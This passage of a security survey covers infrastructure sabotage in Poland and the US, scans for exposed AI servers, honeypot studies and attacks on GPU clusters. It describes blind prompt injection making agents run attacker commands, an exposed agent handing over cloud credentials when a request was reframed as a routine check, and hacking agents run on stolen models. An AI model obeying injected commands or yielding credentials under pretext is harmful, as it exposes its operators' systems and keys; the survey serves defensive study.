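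These attackers want control for a few hours or days so they can demand money. Mandiant tends to see serious cases in which the victim has hired outside investigators, so the shift may be weaker among ransomware victims in general. Kutscher recommends keeping backups outside the company's main login system, in storage that nobody can alter, and giving very few people access to virtualisation managers.

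### The December 2025 attacks on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during a period of snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, describes the attacks as purely destructive and compares them to arson.

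At the wind and solar farms, the attackers got in through firewalls that accepted remote logins with only a password. They then damaged the equipment that links each farm to the grid operator, often by logging in with default passwords. They installed corrupted firmware on some controllers, which made them restart endlessly. The operators lost remote control of the farms, which kept generating electricity.

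The attack on the large heating plant had a longer history. Between March and July 2025, an intruder explored the network, showed particular interest in machines with "scada" (a common term for industrial control systems) in their names, and copied the password database. Unauthorised activity appeared again late in the year. On 29 December the attacker sent a wiper, a program that destroys files, to computers across the network, with no ransom demand. It had started on more than 100 machines when security software that watches for suspicious behaviour detected changes to decoy files and stopped it. The attacker tried a modified version the same day, but that also failed.

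In August 2026, CERT Polska disclosed another attack in its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. The attacker shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system at a smaller heating plant serving about 50,000 residents. The attacker had started from a compromised wind farm, whose cellular router was on a private mobile network run by the grid operator. A controller at the heating plant was on the same network and still had its default password. The network let any connected device contact any other, so the attacker could cross from the wind farm to the heating plant.

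The plant's staff restored the equipment quickly, and no customers lost heat or electricity. Because maintenance was under way, they initially blamed a contractor's mistake. Proving that it was an attack took more than three months, because the attacker had wrecked the controller used to break in and the staff had erased the logs on other controllers by resetting them. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* explains that investigators could reconstruct the attack only because one router's older software had kept its logs through a factory reset. Sabotage can therefore be recorded as an ordinary fault, and the same might happen in a training cluster, where breakdowns are frequent.

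The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* warns that the attack could have left 500,000 people without electricity, but CERT Polska gives a similar number only for the large plant's heating customers. CERT Polska also reports that losing all 30 wind and solar farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

### How investigators infer an aim

The Polish case makes it more plausible that Volt Typhoon's intrusions were pre-positioning. If the large heating plant had expelled its intruder in July 2025, investigators would have found stolen passwords, an interest in control systems and no damage, much as they did at US utilities. Five months later, someone tried to wipe the plant's computers. However, CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same attacker was responsible in both periods. The attack on the smaller plant also shows that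 sabotage does not require long preparation, since the attacker shut down the turbine after only 11 days in the network.

China's government denies involvement in Volt Typhoon. In 2024 its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center argued that the activity looked more like the work of a ransomware gang. That explanation fits poorly with the behaviour CISA describes, since a gang with years of access to a utility would probably demand money at some point.

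It is harder to rule out ordinary espionage. Spies also wait quietly, and a military planner might want to know how an opponent's power and water systems work without having decided to attack them. The lack of visible data theft is only limited evidence against espionage, because Volt Typhoon deleted logs and few organisations keep them for five years, so investigators could have missed earlier thefts. The attempts to reach control equipment are better evidence of pre-positioning, because a spy gains little from being able to operate a pump. On balance, the published record favours pre-positioning, but the agencies have not released most of the underlying case evidence.

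Even if the agencies are right, an intruder who can disrupt a system has not necessarily decided to do so. Montgomery (2026), drawing on his military background, told a congressional hearing that Volt Typhoon was "operational preparation of the battlefield". Testimony published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) focuses more on how China could use the access in a crisis to coerce or deter the United States, or to delay its decisions. Utility Dive notes that nobody has attributed a US blackout to a cyberattack. That fits both espionage and pre-positioning, because an intruder waiting for a crisis would also cause no disruption until then.

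Investigators also judge aims by who the attackers are, which can be uncertain too. CERT Polska linked the December attacks to the group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, which Western governments identify as Center 16 of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB). The security companies ESET and Dragos had linked the attacks to a different group with moderate confidence, according to The Hacker News (2026). CERT-EU attributes the attempted wiping at a Polish renewable energy operator to Sandworm, a Russian military intelligence unit. In July 2026 the UK and EU member states publicly blamed Center 16.

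The attacker's identity affects whether the attacks represent a change of aim. Sandworm has a long record of sabotage, including attacks on Ukraine's power grid. CERT Polska knew of no public reports of earlier destructive attacks by Static Tundra. NSA's *Improve Router Hygiene to Protect Against Russian State-Sponsored Targeting* (2026) describes more than a decade of Center 16 activity against network equipment, in which the unit mainly looked for poorly configured routers and copied their settings. If the UK and EU are right, a unit known mostly for gaining access has begun using it to cause damage. *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), holds Center 16 responsible for both espionage and sabotage.

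One such case does not establish a wider trend. Volt Typhoon was inside some networks by early 2019 at the latest, and Center 16 was breaking into routers years before that, so some of the apparent growth in long-term access may come from investigators finding old intrusions. Recent totals do not settle whether there is such a trend. Holyrood, a Scottish political magazine, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre dealt with more than 200 incidents related to critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026, and that about 75% were believed to have links to hostile states. That share is far larger than in general breach statistics, but critical infrastructure is the kind of target that interests states most, and the figure does not separate spying from preparation for sabotage.

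## Internet scans for exposed AI servers

Researchers can look for poorly protected AI servers before an incident occurs by scanning the internet for machines that accept requests from anyone. Such scans have found many thousands of open AI servers, but the totals vary widely. Counts for Ollama, a popular free program for running language models on one's own computer, range from about 1,100 to 175,000.

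### How a scan works

A server accepts internet connections at an IP address and a numbered port. A scanner tries a product's usual ports at many addresses and compares each reply with the product's known features. Ollama, for example, normally uses port 11434, and its reply includes the words "Ollama is running". Companies such as Censys, Shodan and FOFA scan continually and keep searchable indexes of the results, so many researchers search an index instead of running their own scan.

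An index can include servers that have since gone offline, and a scan of the usual ports can miss servers on other ports. Censys' *Ollama Drama* found over 25% of the Ollama servers on a port other than the usual one. A reply to a scan shows only that outsiders can reach the program. To learn whether they can use it, a researcher has to send another request, such as asking for a list of its models or an answer to a short prompt. Most researchers stop there, because running commands on a stranger's server would itself be an intrusion.

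### Why so many AI servers are open

By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. According to its documentation, sharing it on a network requires changing one setting, and the example value makes Ollama accept connections from every network the computer is on. The instructions for sharing do not mention a password or a firewall. After the change, only colleagues can connect to a computer behind an office firewall, but anyone can connect to a rented cloud server without one. *InferD* therefore treats exposure as a predictable result of the documented setup for several users, not simply as carelessness.

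*Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) finds that many AI programs are designed for a trusted local environment. Developers want the software to be quick to try, so they often leave the login off by default or document it poorly. Container software can then make a service reachable from outside without the operator noticing. Marr, in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, reports that many newly installed AI programs log any visitor straight into an account with full control. Marr works for Intruder, a company that sells scans for such weaknesses.

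The makers of Ray, a program that spreads AI work over many machines, deliberately left out a login. Anyscale, the company behind it, argued that Ray is designed to run any code sent by anyone who can reach its dashboard, so the protection has to be outside the cluster. It did not consider the missing login a vulnerability or even a bug. The US vulnerability database marks its entry, NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, as disputed.

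Anyscale's argument holds as long as the network is private, but a single firewall mistake gives outsiders access to the whole cluster. The company has since changed its approach. Saglam (2025) wrote in Anyscale's *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* that the old arrangement was sufficient in trusted environments but "not ideal for shared or cloud-hosted deployments". In November 2025, Ray gained an optional login. It was off by default, which the security company VulnCheck treated as a flaw in itself and rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity.

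### How many servers are exposed

In the broadest count, Hou and colleagues searched FOFA's index on 20 April 2025 for 15 programs that people use to run language models or build on them. They found 320,102 services, including 155,423 Ollama servers. For most of the programs, they then sent requests without a login to a sample of the services. About 80% of the sampled Ollama servers responded to at least one request, compared with under 3% for vLLM, a model server built to handle many requests, and under 1% for Open WebUI, a chat page for models. Applying each program's rate to its total suggests that about 133,000 of the services would respond to requests without a login, and that about 94% of those are Ollama servers.

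Even that estimate is probably too high because the index contains duplicates. One web domain accounts for 6,206 entries, all served from two IP addresses. Hou and colleagues attribute such clusters to automated setups that reuse the same files, but a decoy imitating many AI programs could produce the same pattern. The 320,102 services also include about 29,000 entries for Jupyter Notebook and FastAPI, programming tools that people often use for work unrelated to AI.

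SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, gives the highest Ollama count, 175,108 hosts over 293 days of scanning. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a little over 30% were in China. The total includes every host seen during the period, even the 36% seen only once. Home IP addresses often change, so one computer may be counted as several hosts. About 23,000 hosts produced most of the observations, and this number is a better guide to how many servers an attacker could use regularly.

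Many of the hosts probably belong to hobbyists or small teams. SentinelOne places 56% on the networks of fixed-line telecom companies, which include home internet providers, although another classification of the same data puts telecom and home networks at 32%. The most common models had 8 to 14 billion parameters, and most were compressed to fit on ordinary hardware, which is worth much less to a thief than a server with eight H100 chips.

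For a 2026 scan, Marr searched public logs of website certificates for names that suggest AI, such as those beginning with "ai" or "llm", and found about a million exposed services. Some may not have been AI services, since the name was often the only clue. The services included more than 5,200 Ollama servers. Marr sent the prompt "Hello" to those that listed a model, and 1,652 of them, or about 31% of all the Ollama servers, answered without requiring a login.

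| Source | Date | Method | Ollama servers | Answered a prompt without a login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | FOFA's index | 155,423 | 57% of a sample of 384 |
| SentinelOne | Published January 2026 | Repeated scans over 293 days | 175,108 | Not reported |
| Marr | 2026 | Names in certificate logs | Over 5,200 | 31% |
| Censys | Before the joint project | Scan of all ports | 10,600 | 14% |

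Marr compares his 31% with 18% in a Cisco study from September 2025 and concludes that the problem is getting worse. But Cisco found its servers through Shodan, so the two samples may differ for reasons unrelated to time. The insecurestack post *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* repeated Cisco's Shodan search in April 2026 and found over 25,000 Ollama servers, up from 1,139. It attributes only part of the rise to improvements in Shodan's detection. Better detection may explain more of the rise than the post suggests, since FOFA's index already listed 155,423 servers five months before Cisco's search. The number of open servers may well be growing, but these counts cannot show how fast.

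### What an outsider can do

An open Ollama server mainly exposes its computing power and a list of its models. Some servers also accept requests to delete models or upload them elsewhere, which could let a thief copy them. Such copying is seldom a serious loss, because the most common models in SentinelOne's data (Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2) are free to download. A company that had trained its own model would lose more. Marr also found 518 models on these servers that forwarded requests to well-known commercial models, potentially at the owner's expense.

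SentinelOne considers tool calling the most serious risk. Over 48% of the hosts advertised it, meaning that their models can generate requests for actions such as running a program or searching a database. A separate program normally has to carry out these requests, so the share of hosts where a stranger could trigger such actions is probably much smaller.

Other products are less often open, but some would give an intruder more control:

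| Product | What an open copy could allow | What the scans found |
|---|---|---|
| Open WebUI, a chat page | Use of the connected models | 24 of over 12,000 had no login |
| ComfyUI, an image generator | Viewing past jobs, submitting new ones and sometimes running code through add-ons | 11% of a sample responded |
| Flowise, a tool for building AI agents | Changing the agents and using the accounts connected to them | 92 of over 2,650 were open |
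| Jupyter Notebook | Running code on the server | 14% of a sample responded, but only with version details |
| Ray | Running code across a cluster | 315 hosts affected in March 2024 |

The Jupyter figures come from Hou and colleagues. None of their requests for the functions that run code got a successful response. The Ray count comes from Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024). It is much smaller than the Ollama totals, but one Ray dashboard can control many machines, and attackers used open dashboards in the ShadowRay campaign.

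An open Flowise server can be dangerous even when it hides its stored credentials. On one such server, Marr could see a list of credentials but not their values. An attacker could still have told the server's agent to use them, for example to fetch data from a connected service. Some chatbot sites in his scan did show their keys to paid models in plain text.

### Exposed tool servers

AI agents often reach other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server gives an agent a list of tools, such as a database search, and runs the ones it requests. The server often logs in to the database with its own stored password. If the server doesn't require a login, a stranger can get the data without knowing the database password.

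*The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, a July 2026 survey by the cloud-security company Wiz, found MCP in 80% of the cloud environments in its data. About one in six of those environments exposed at least one MCP server to the internet. Around 70% of the exposed servers listed all their tools to an anonymous visitor, 42% returned real data when Wiz used a tool, and 10% gave access to a sensitive system. One server revealed a named person's retirement-account balance.

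The gap between 70% and 10% matters because some MCP servers are meant to be public. Wiz notes that a well-built server can show its tools to everyone and still refuse to run them without a login. Wiz did not run tools that could change or delete anything, so its survey does not show how many of those would have worked. Wiz also found servers where the tool was an AI agent with control of the machine. One agent refused a direct request for cloud credentials but provided them when Wiz described the request as a routine check.

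Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 MCP services at 8,758 IP addresses on 28 April 2026. Censys read the servers' lists of tools without running any. About 90 servers listed tools whose names suggest that they run commands. On 18 hosts, Censys found what looked like the passwords and keys of a company's live systems, but concluded that they were most likely decoys or test setups. The count passed 21,000 by 6 May, apparently mainly because Censys had started looking only on 24 April and was still finding existing servers.

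Wiz and Censys also disagree about which version of MCP the exposed servers use. Wiz reports that nearly all of them use the original version, which had no login mechanism, while Censys reports that 89.4% use the March 2025 version, which added one. The scanners may have caused this difference, because an MCP server normally replies with the version the visitor requests if it supports that version. Even the newer version does not require operators to turn on a login, so the version number is a poor measure of safety.

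None of these scans can establish whether anyone has attacked the servers. An open server may have had no visitors except researchers, or an intruder may have been using it for months. Honeypots are better suited to detecting attacks.

### What a firewall or a login would change

A firewall that blocks outside connections would remove most of these servers from the scans and protect them from attackers who find targets the same way. The firewall works even if the software on the server has no login. But it does little against an intruder already on the network or an attack that comes through an employee's browser.

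*CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) describes an attack of the latter kind. A developer runs Ray on a laptop, where only programs on that laptop can reach it, and then visits a malicious web page. The page tricks the browser into treating Ray as part of the same website, and can then send Ray commands. The firewall does not help because the commands come from the developer's own machine. Requiring a secret login token would stop the attack, since the page cannot read or guess the token. Ray's makers fixed the flaw in November 2025, and CISA added it to its list of exploited flaws in August 2026.

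Ray is making the token a default in stages. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns it on for clusters on a single computer, but an operator who starts a cluster by hand without creating a token gets only a warning. From version 2.61, a cluster started by hand will not start without a token unless the operator switches the login off. Clusters on older versions will not get these defaults until someone upgrades them.

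The token never expires, and an eavesdropper can read it if the connection is not encrypted. Everyone who uses a cluster shares the same token, and Ray's *Security* page warns that Ray does not isolate one user's jobs from another's. A thief who copies the token from one developer's laptop and can reach the cluster's network could therefore run code anywhere on the cluster. The page advises operators to keep the cluster on a private network even with the login on.

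## Honeypot studies of attacks on model servers

To learn whether anyone takes advantage of open AI servers, researchers have set up honeypots that imitate them. Most visitors only checked whether the server worked and which models it had. A minority tried to steal keys, mine cryptocurrency or use the models for their own work, including hacking in a few cases.

### How a decoy model server works

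A decoy has to look like a working server without doing what attackers ask. *InferD*, built by Hammouchi and Lenzini of the University of Luxembourg, does this with prewritten replies. It answers a request for the available models with one of 15 to 20 prepared lists. It answers a prompt with one of 40 to 60 prepared answers, changing small details so that repeated replies are not identical. InferD records what the visitor tried to do, but runs no model and none of the visitor's code. A firewall rule stops it from opening connections to other machines, so an attacker could not use it against someone else even if it had a bug.

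Some decoys for other kinds of server use a real language model to write their replies, which makes them more convincing. Hammouchi and Lenzini decided against this for InferD because it costs money and gives attackers a live model to abuse. As a result, a visitor can expose InferD by asking a question with a checkable answer. InferD also replies faster than a real model would, and a visitor who sends a command and waits for its effect will see nothing happen. Skilled attackers are the most likely to make such checks and leave, so InferD probably undercounts them.

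InferD imitates 14 services, which Hammouchi and Lenzini divide into two "surfaces". Nine are programs that organisations run themselves, such as Ollama and Jupyter, which attackers find by scanning for open ports. The other five are online services that require a key, such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers can plant fake keys for attackers to steal, and InferD recognises each one if somebody uses it. Some of its replies to requests made with a fake key contain a unique marker. If the marker appears in a later request, the attacker has probably fed the reply to another AI model.

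Hammouchi and Lenzini designed InferD for five classes of adversary:

- Scanners send a few standard requests to every address and rarely return.
- Fingerprinters list a server's models and software versions.
- Credential abusers try out stolen or guessed keys.
- Exploit operators attack particular software flaws.
- Agentic actors hold longer sessions in which they try to use the server's tools, or pass its output to another model.

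The first trial ran for eight weeks between May and July 2026 and recorded 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses in 61 countries. Most addresses (71%) sent a single request. Nobody used the fake keys, and there were no long sessions with tools. Hammouchi and Lenzini had not yet placed the keys where thieves look for them, so the trial provides little evidence about how common key theft is.

### The field studies and what they can measure

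Most of the other studies come from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. These studies include GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs*, Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* and Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction*. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports on decoys run by another such company, Pillar Security. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), from the Technical University of Denmark, provides an independent comparison using four decoys that imitated Ollama.

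| Study | Decoys | Period | Recorded activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GreyNoise | Ollama | October 2025 to January 2026 | 91,403 sessions |
| Cohen and Fogel | Model servers and MCP servers | December 2025 to January 2026 | 35,000 sessions |
| Zenity | Model servers, gateways and agents in several regions | 2026 | Nearly 10,000 attack attempts |
| Wiz | LiteLLM, Flowise, Ollama and others | 90 days, published by September 2026 | No totals |
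| *InferD* | 14 services on one server | May to July 2026 | 24,192 requests |
| Elzer and colleagues | Four Ollama decoys | 29 June to 20 September 2026 | 290,887 requests |

These totals are not comparable, since a session can contain many requests and each company decides what counts as an attack. A few busy senders can also dominate a total. In the Danish study, one address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, or 22% of all requests to the four decoys, while the typical visitor to a decoy sent two or three. The number of addresses or separate campaigns better indicates how many people are interested, although one person can use many addresses.

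Decoys mainly attract people who search the whole internet for open servers. A spy who wants a particular company's models has no reason to visit an unknown machine at a rented address, and would more likely start with the company's staff or network equipment. Decoys also cannot detect attacks made through software packages. These studies therefore cannot measure how often capable attackers target leading AI companies.

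### Cataloguing

Elzer and colleagues found that 79% of the requests they recorded were only for information about the server and its models. Another 19% used the models, but mostly for trivial tasks. The most common task was doing sums, with more than 31,000 requests. Others included repeating a word or reversing a string of letters. The answers quickly show whether a model works and roughly how capable it is. They can also expose a decoy with fixed replies, which is why two of the four Danish decoys could do simple sums and repeat words on request.

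GreyNoise saw the largest cataloguing campaign. From 28 December 2025, two IP addresses generated 80,469 sessions in eleven days, or 88% of the sessions in its study. They tried more than 73 model endpoints, covering every major model family, including commercial models that Ollama servers do not normally offer. GreyNoise concludes that the sender was looking for misconfigured gateways that would forward a stranger's requests to a paid account. The prompts were harmless, such as "hi" or a question about the number of US states, probably to avoid setting off alarms.

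GreyNoise considers the sender a professional attacker because both addresses had previously been used to try to exploit more than 200 other software flaws. This history makes a criminal purpose likely, but the sender stole and damaged nothing during the sessions.

The other campaign that GreyNoise describes came from 62 addresses in 27 countries and tried to make servers contact an outside address. An attacker can use a flaw that allows this to reach machines that only the server can connect to. The campaign peaked at Christmas, with 1,688 sessions in 48 hours. The senders confirmed their successes with a public callback service that security researchers commonly use, so GreyNoise thinks they were probably researchers or people hunting bugs for rewards. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* describes similar probes over three weeks in spring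 2026, but attributes them to "threat actors". A decoy records the same request whether a researcher or an attacker sends it, so the label depends partly on the analyst's judgment.

One cataloguer using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, accidentally sent a working session through one of Zenity's decoys. The session exposed a program for finding open servers running LiteLLM, a popular free model gateway, along with results the program had already collected.

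### Key theft

A LiteLLM gateway attracts thieves because it holds a company's keys to AI providers and a master key that gives control of the gateway itself. InferD's first notable capture was a credential-collecting program that arrived in 601 requests from three addresses. The requests misused a LiteLLM feature that lets an administrator test a tool by starting it. A vulnerable copy of LiteLLM starts whatever program the request names, so the attackers supplied their own program.

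That program would have searched the machine for about 80 named settings and about two dozen key formats, including those used by AI companies, cloud platforms and payment services. On a cloud server, it would also have requested the server's own credentials and used them to open the company's password stores. It would then have returned the stolen keys inside LiteLLM's normal reply, disguised as a tool description, so a defender who monitors only for unusual outgoing connections would miss the theft.

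A larger version of the program appeared three days after the first and covered more cloud systems, so somebody was still developing it. All three addresses identified their software with the same unusual text, which suggests a shared tool but not necessarily a single operator.

Zenity's decoys also recorded almost 3,000 attempts to steal keys by making LiteLLM send a request to a server the attackers controlled, with the master key and the providers' keys attached. The attackers used more than 20 addresses. LiteLLM's developers had tried to fix the flaw that made this possible in 2024, but attackers found a way around the fix that worked in several later releases.

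In Wiz's study, some attackers took the master key from the running program's memory because it was not stored in any file. They had to know how LiteLLM works internally or use a tool written by someone who did. The same attackers also asked the gateway which model was answering. Wiz believes this helped them decide whether to steal the keys, use the models through the gateway or move on.

Attackers can also exploit a new flaw quickly. A LiteLLM flaw that let attackers run commands became public on 10 April 2026, and Zenity saw the first attempts to exploit it within five days. Over six weeks, eight IP addresses sent nearly 600 requests, which progressed from simple tests to attempts to run commands. All these attacks targeted genuine copies of LiteLLM and were separate from the poisoned release.

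### Cryptomining

Some of the intruders in Wiz's study exploited the same LiteLLM test feature as the key thieves in InferD's trial, but installed a cryptocurrency miner. Both groups returned the output of their commands inside the description of a fake tool, so the break-in alone was not enough to tell their aims apart.

The mining program deleted its installation files and kept running in memory, leaving little for an administrator to find. On another decoy, an intruder put a miner in a folder named after the settings folder of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where it would look normal on a server full of AI software.

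Wiz also found attackers using what it calls blind prompt injection against AI agents. The attacker sends an agent text with instructions to run a command that makes the server contact an address the attacker controls. The attacker cannot see the agent's output, but the contact confirms that the agent ran the command. A further command can then fetch the mining program. Wiz recorded the commands that ran on its decoys but not the original prompts, so it reconstructed the prompts' wording. The attack works only on agents that can run system commands.

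These miners produced Monero, a cryptocurrency whose mining method favours ordinary processors over AI chips. The attackers could therefore have profited from almost any server, and AI software mainly gave them an easy way to break in. Elzer and colleagues also recorded requests to create a new model that hid attempts to install a Monero miner.

### Free use and hacking tools

Other visitors wanted to use the models. Zenity describes a group that ran five AI agents and sent their requests to one of Zenity's decoys after the group's paid credits had run out. Error messages showed that the group had set up the decoy as a regular backup for its paid providers.

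An AI agent needs a model to decide what to do next, and its operator can connect it to an open server without exploiting a software flaw, by entering the server's address in the agent's settings. Model servers generally do not remember earlier requests, so the agent sends its full instructions and list of tools each time. If the server is a decoy, its owner can read all of this.

In March 2026, Zenity Labs, Zenity's research group, recorded three operators who tried to use its decoys as the model behind hacking tools. One directed Strix, an AI agent that looks for weaknesses in websites, at a French auction site. The attempt failed, and repeated commands to try again suggest that a person was steering the agent. A second operator connected HexStrike AI, which gives a model access to 150 hacking tools, but named no target. The third used Codex with instructions for analysing how websites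 work internally, including one to leave out ethical warnings.

Zenity's research summary refers to attacks on "live third parties", but only the Strix case in these reports clearly had an outside target. Professional testers also use Strix and HexStrike, but a tester with the auction site's permission would have little reason to run the work through a stranger's server.

*LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes a more developed tool. On 12 June 2026 the security company Sysdig, where Clark works, saw someone in India run an automated attack program that used a model on an open Ollama server. Clark says only that Sysdig could observe the server, and does not call it a honeypot. The program identified the software on a target, matched it to known flaws, wrote an attack, and searched the files it obtained for passwords. In one version of the program, the model only proposed attacks, and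 separate code checked whether they had worked.

The program had requested commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by name, although Ollama does not offer them. Clark infers that the program's developer had switched from paid services to the free server. The developer added and rewrote stages during the first session, which lasted eight and a half hours, and returned two days later with the additions in place. Every target was on a private practice network. Clark accepts that the tool could have a legitimate purpose, though using the server without permission was still theft.

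The Danish decoys recorded no use of this kind in 84 days. It may be rare, since Zenity reports only a handful of cases from its whole fleet. Attackers who do this want computing power for a further attack, much as criminals take over old routers to hide their traffic. The server's owner might notice only that the machine is busier than usual.

### LLMjacking as a business

Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking in May 2024 to describe attackers using stolen cloud credentials to run paid models. The term now also covers attackers' use of open servers.

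Cohen and Fogel describe three stages in the trade. Automated scanners first look for open servers, often using Shodan or Censys. Two to eight hours later, on average, other machines test the servers found, trying placeholder keys and checking which models respond and how well. A marketplace then sells access to more than 30 model providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price. It advertises on Discord and Telegram and accepts cryptocurrency and PayPal.

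Cohen and Fogel use the marketplace's hosting and other technical records to link it to the testing machines. One of GreyNoise's two cataloguing addresses, which produced 30,514 sessions, belongs to the same block of addresses. The two companies may therefore have observed the same operation, although unrelated customers of one hosting company can also have neighbouring addresses. If it was the same operation, the companies' totals are not independent evidence of a growing threat.

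Not all buyers have criminal aims. According to *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which examines deceptive claims about resold models, high prices and regional restrictions push students and researchers towards unofficial sellers. Criminals have other reasons to want cheap access to strong models. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* notes that the uncensored models sold on underground forums cost money and are much less capable than leading commercial ones.

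A seller of cheap AI access may be using free services rather than keys stolen from other customers. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 513 open-source projects that turn free chatbots and coding tools into a service other programs can use. Such a relay passes a customer's request to the chatbot as if an ordinary user had typed it, then returns the answer. Some projects switch between several accounts to get around the free limits. Of the 62 AI services with available terms, 58 prohibit at least one of these practices. The AI company pays for this freeloading, while the use of a stolen key is billed to the customer it was stolen from.

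Sellers may also misrepresent the model. Elzer and colleagues recorded 172 requests with instructions for the model to pretend to be a more capable one, such as Kimi K2.7 Code. A reseller could use such an instruction to pass off a small open model as an expensive one, though the senders may have had other reasons.

The possible loss from a stolen key is easy to estimate. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million tokens sent to the model and $40 per million tokens it writes. Anthropic's *Rate limits* gives a limit for this model of 500,000 tokens in and 100,000 tokens out per minute, though an individual customer's limit may differ. The calculation for a thief who uses the full allowance is:

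- Input: 0.5 million × $8 per million = $4 a minute
- Output: 0.1 million × $40 per million = $4 a minute
- Total: $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day

At the marketplace's discounts, a reseller could earn about $4,600 to $6,900 a day from this key. The actual bill would probably be lower than the maximum, because buyers are unlikely to use the full allowance day and night. The maximum daily bill is about 21 times the $540 a day that a server with eight H100 chips would rent for, which helps explain why thieves look for keys. Sysdig's worst-case estimate in 2024 was higher, at $46,000 a day.

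A customer can cap the loss by setting a spending limit. Anthropic refuses further requests once the limit is reached. The thief in this example would use up a $1,000 limit in about two hours. The company's own programs would then stop working too, unless they had a separate account or someone raised the limit. An open server that runs only its own models doesn't create this kind of bill, but its owner pays for the electricity and may find the service slower.

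### A way further in

By late January 2026, 60% of the traffic to Cohen and Fogel's decoys came from a separate campaign looking for MCP servers, the tool servers that AI agents use. Cohen and Fogel think the campaign was preparing for lateral movement, mainly because of the type of server it looked for. But someone looking for MCP servers could also want to steal data or compile a list to sell.

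The Danish decoys provide more direct evidence, on a small scale. Elzer and colleagues recorded 55 download requests with file paths in place of model names, some pointing to cloud credentials or the keys that administrators use to log in to other machines. Ten more requests were attempts to make the server contact internal addresses. One source tried to exploit a long series of flaws, including some that do not exist or have nothing to do with Ollama, which looks more like automated guesswork than a planned attack on a particular company.

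Extortion hardly appears in these studies. In 27 requests, the sender claimed to have found a flaw and asked for a bitcoin donation, in a message they tried to insert into a model's instructions. But Wiz reports that other researchers have linked Qilin, a ransomware group, to attacks that combine the LiteLLM test feature with another flaw so that the attacker needs no key. A decoy reveals little about what such a group does next, because it has no company network behind it and no files worth a ransom.

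## Reported attacks on training clusters and GPU servers

Reports of actual intrusions show what attackers do with a working AI system better than decoys do. In most published cases, attackers mined cryptocurrency or collected keys. One criminal prepared ransomware that encrypts model files, but no victim has publicly confirmed losing any. Very little is public about attacks on the largest training clusters.

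### ShadowRay

In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported what it considers the first known attacks on AI systems in everyday use. Oligo's *ShadowRay* describes how attackers took over thousands of servers around the world through Ray, a program that spreads AI work over many machines. According to MITRE's *ShadowRay*, the campaign began in September 2023 and affected education, cryptocurrency and biopharmaceutical organisations, among others.

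A Ray cluster has a head machine that assigns work to the other machines. To start a job, a user sends the head a program and its files. The head starts the program, which can then use Ray to run parts of itself on any machine in the cluster. Because Ray had no login, anyone who could connect to the head could run programs on the whole cluster.

Anyscale disputed that the missing login, CVE-2023-48022, was a flaw. Oligo Security found that many development teams, and most tools that check software for known flaws without running it, overlooked the problem because of this dispute. An operator could get a clean result from such a tool and still have an open cluster. The official description in Tenable's *CVE-2023-48022* names only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, although later versions also came without a login.

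A job submitted by an intruder can use the chips and read whatever the owner's programs can read, which may include models, training data, and the keys to databases and cloud storage. MITRE lists computing power and sensitive data among the things the flaw exposes. The intruder could also change a model, but a miner has no reason to.

The number of victims is uncertain. Oligo reported thousands of compromised servers, but Censys counted only 315 affected hosts in March 2024. Oligo may have included the machines behind each exposed head node, which an internet scan cannot detect, and some owners may have closed their clusters before Censys scanned.

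### The self-spreading wave

A larger campaign followed in 2025. eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters* reports that Oligo first noticed it in early November, when attackers were distributing malicious software, with different versions for different regions, through GitLab, a site where developers share code. Oligo Security's *ShadowRay 2.0* explains that the company returned to the subject after seeing Ray in some customers' systems, none of which the attackers had reached.

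Malpedia's *IronErn440*, an entry in a German research institute's catalogue of malicious software, describes how the campaign worked. The attackers sent an exposed cluster a job that downloaded further scripts from GitLab or GitHub. The scripts installed a miner and spread to other exposed clusters. Within a cluster, the attackers used Ray's scheduling to reach the other machines. A task fetched new instructions every 15 minutes, so the attackers could update every infected cluster by editing a file on a public website.

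This arrangement depended on GitLab and GitHub, which both removed the attackers' material. The operation continued anyway, according to FastNetMon's *ShadowRay 2.0* (2025). SecurityWeek's *Two-Year-Old Ray AI Framework Flaw Exploited in Ongoing Campaign* reports that an AI model wrote some of the attackers' programs, which may have made new versions easier to produce.

The attackers mainly wanted computing power for mining. Their scripts shut down rival miners and kept processor use at or below 60% so that the owner would be less likely to notice. But the attackers also opened channels for sending commands by hand, and FastNetMon, which sells protection against DDoS attacks, reports data theft and DDoS attacks on outside websites from the hijacked machines.

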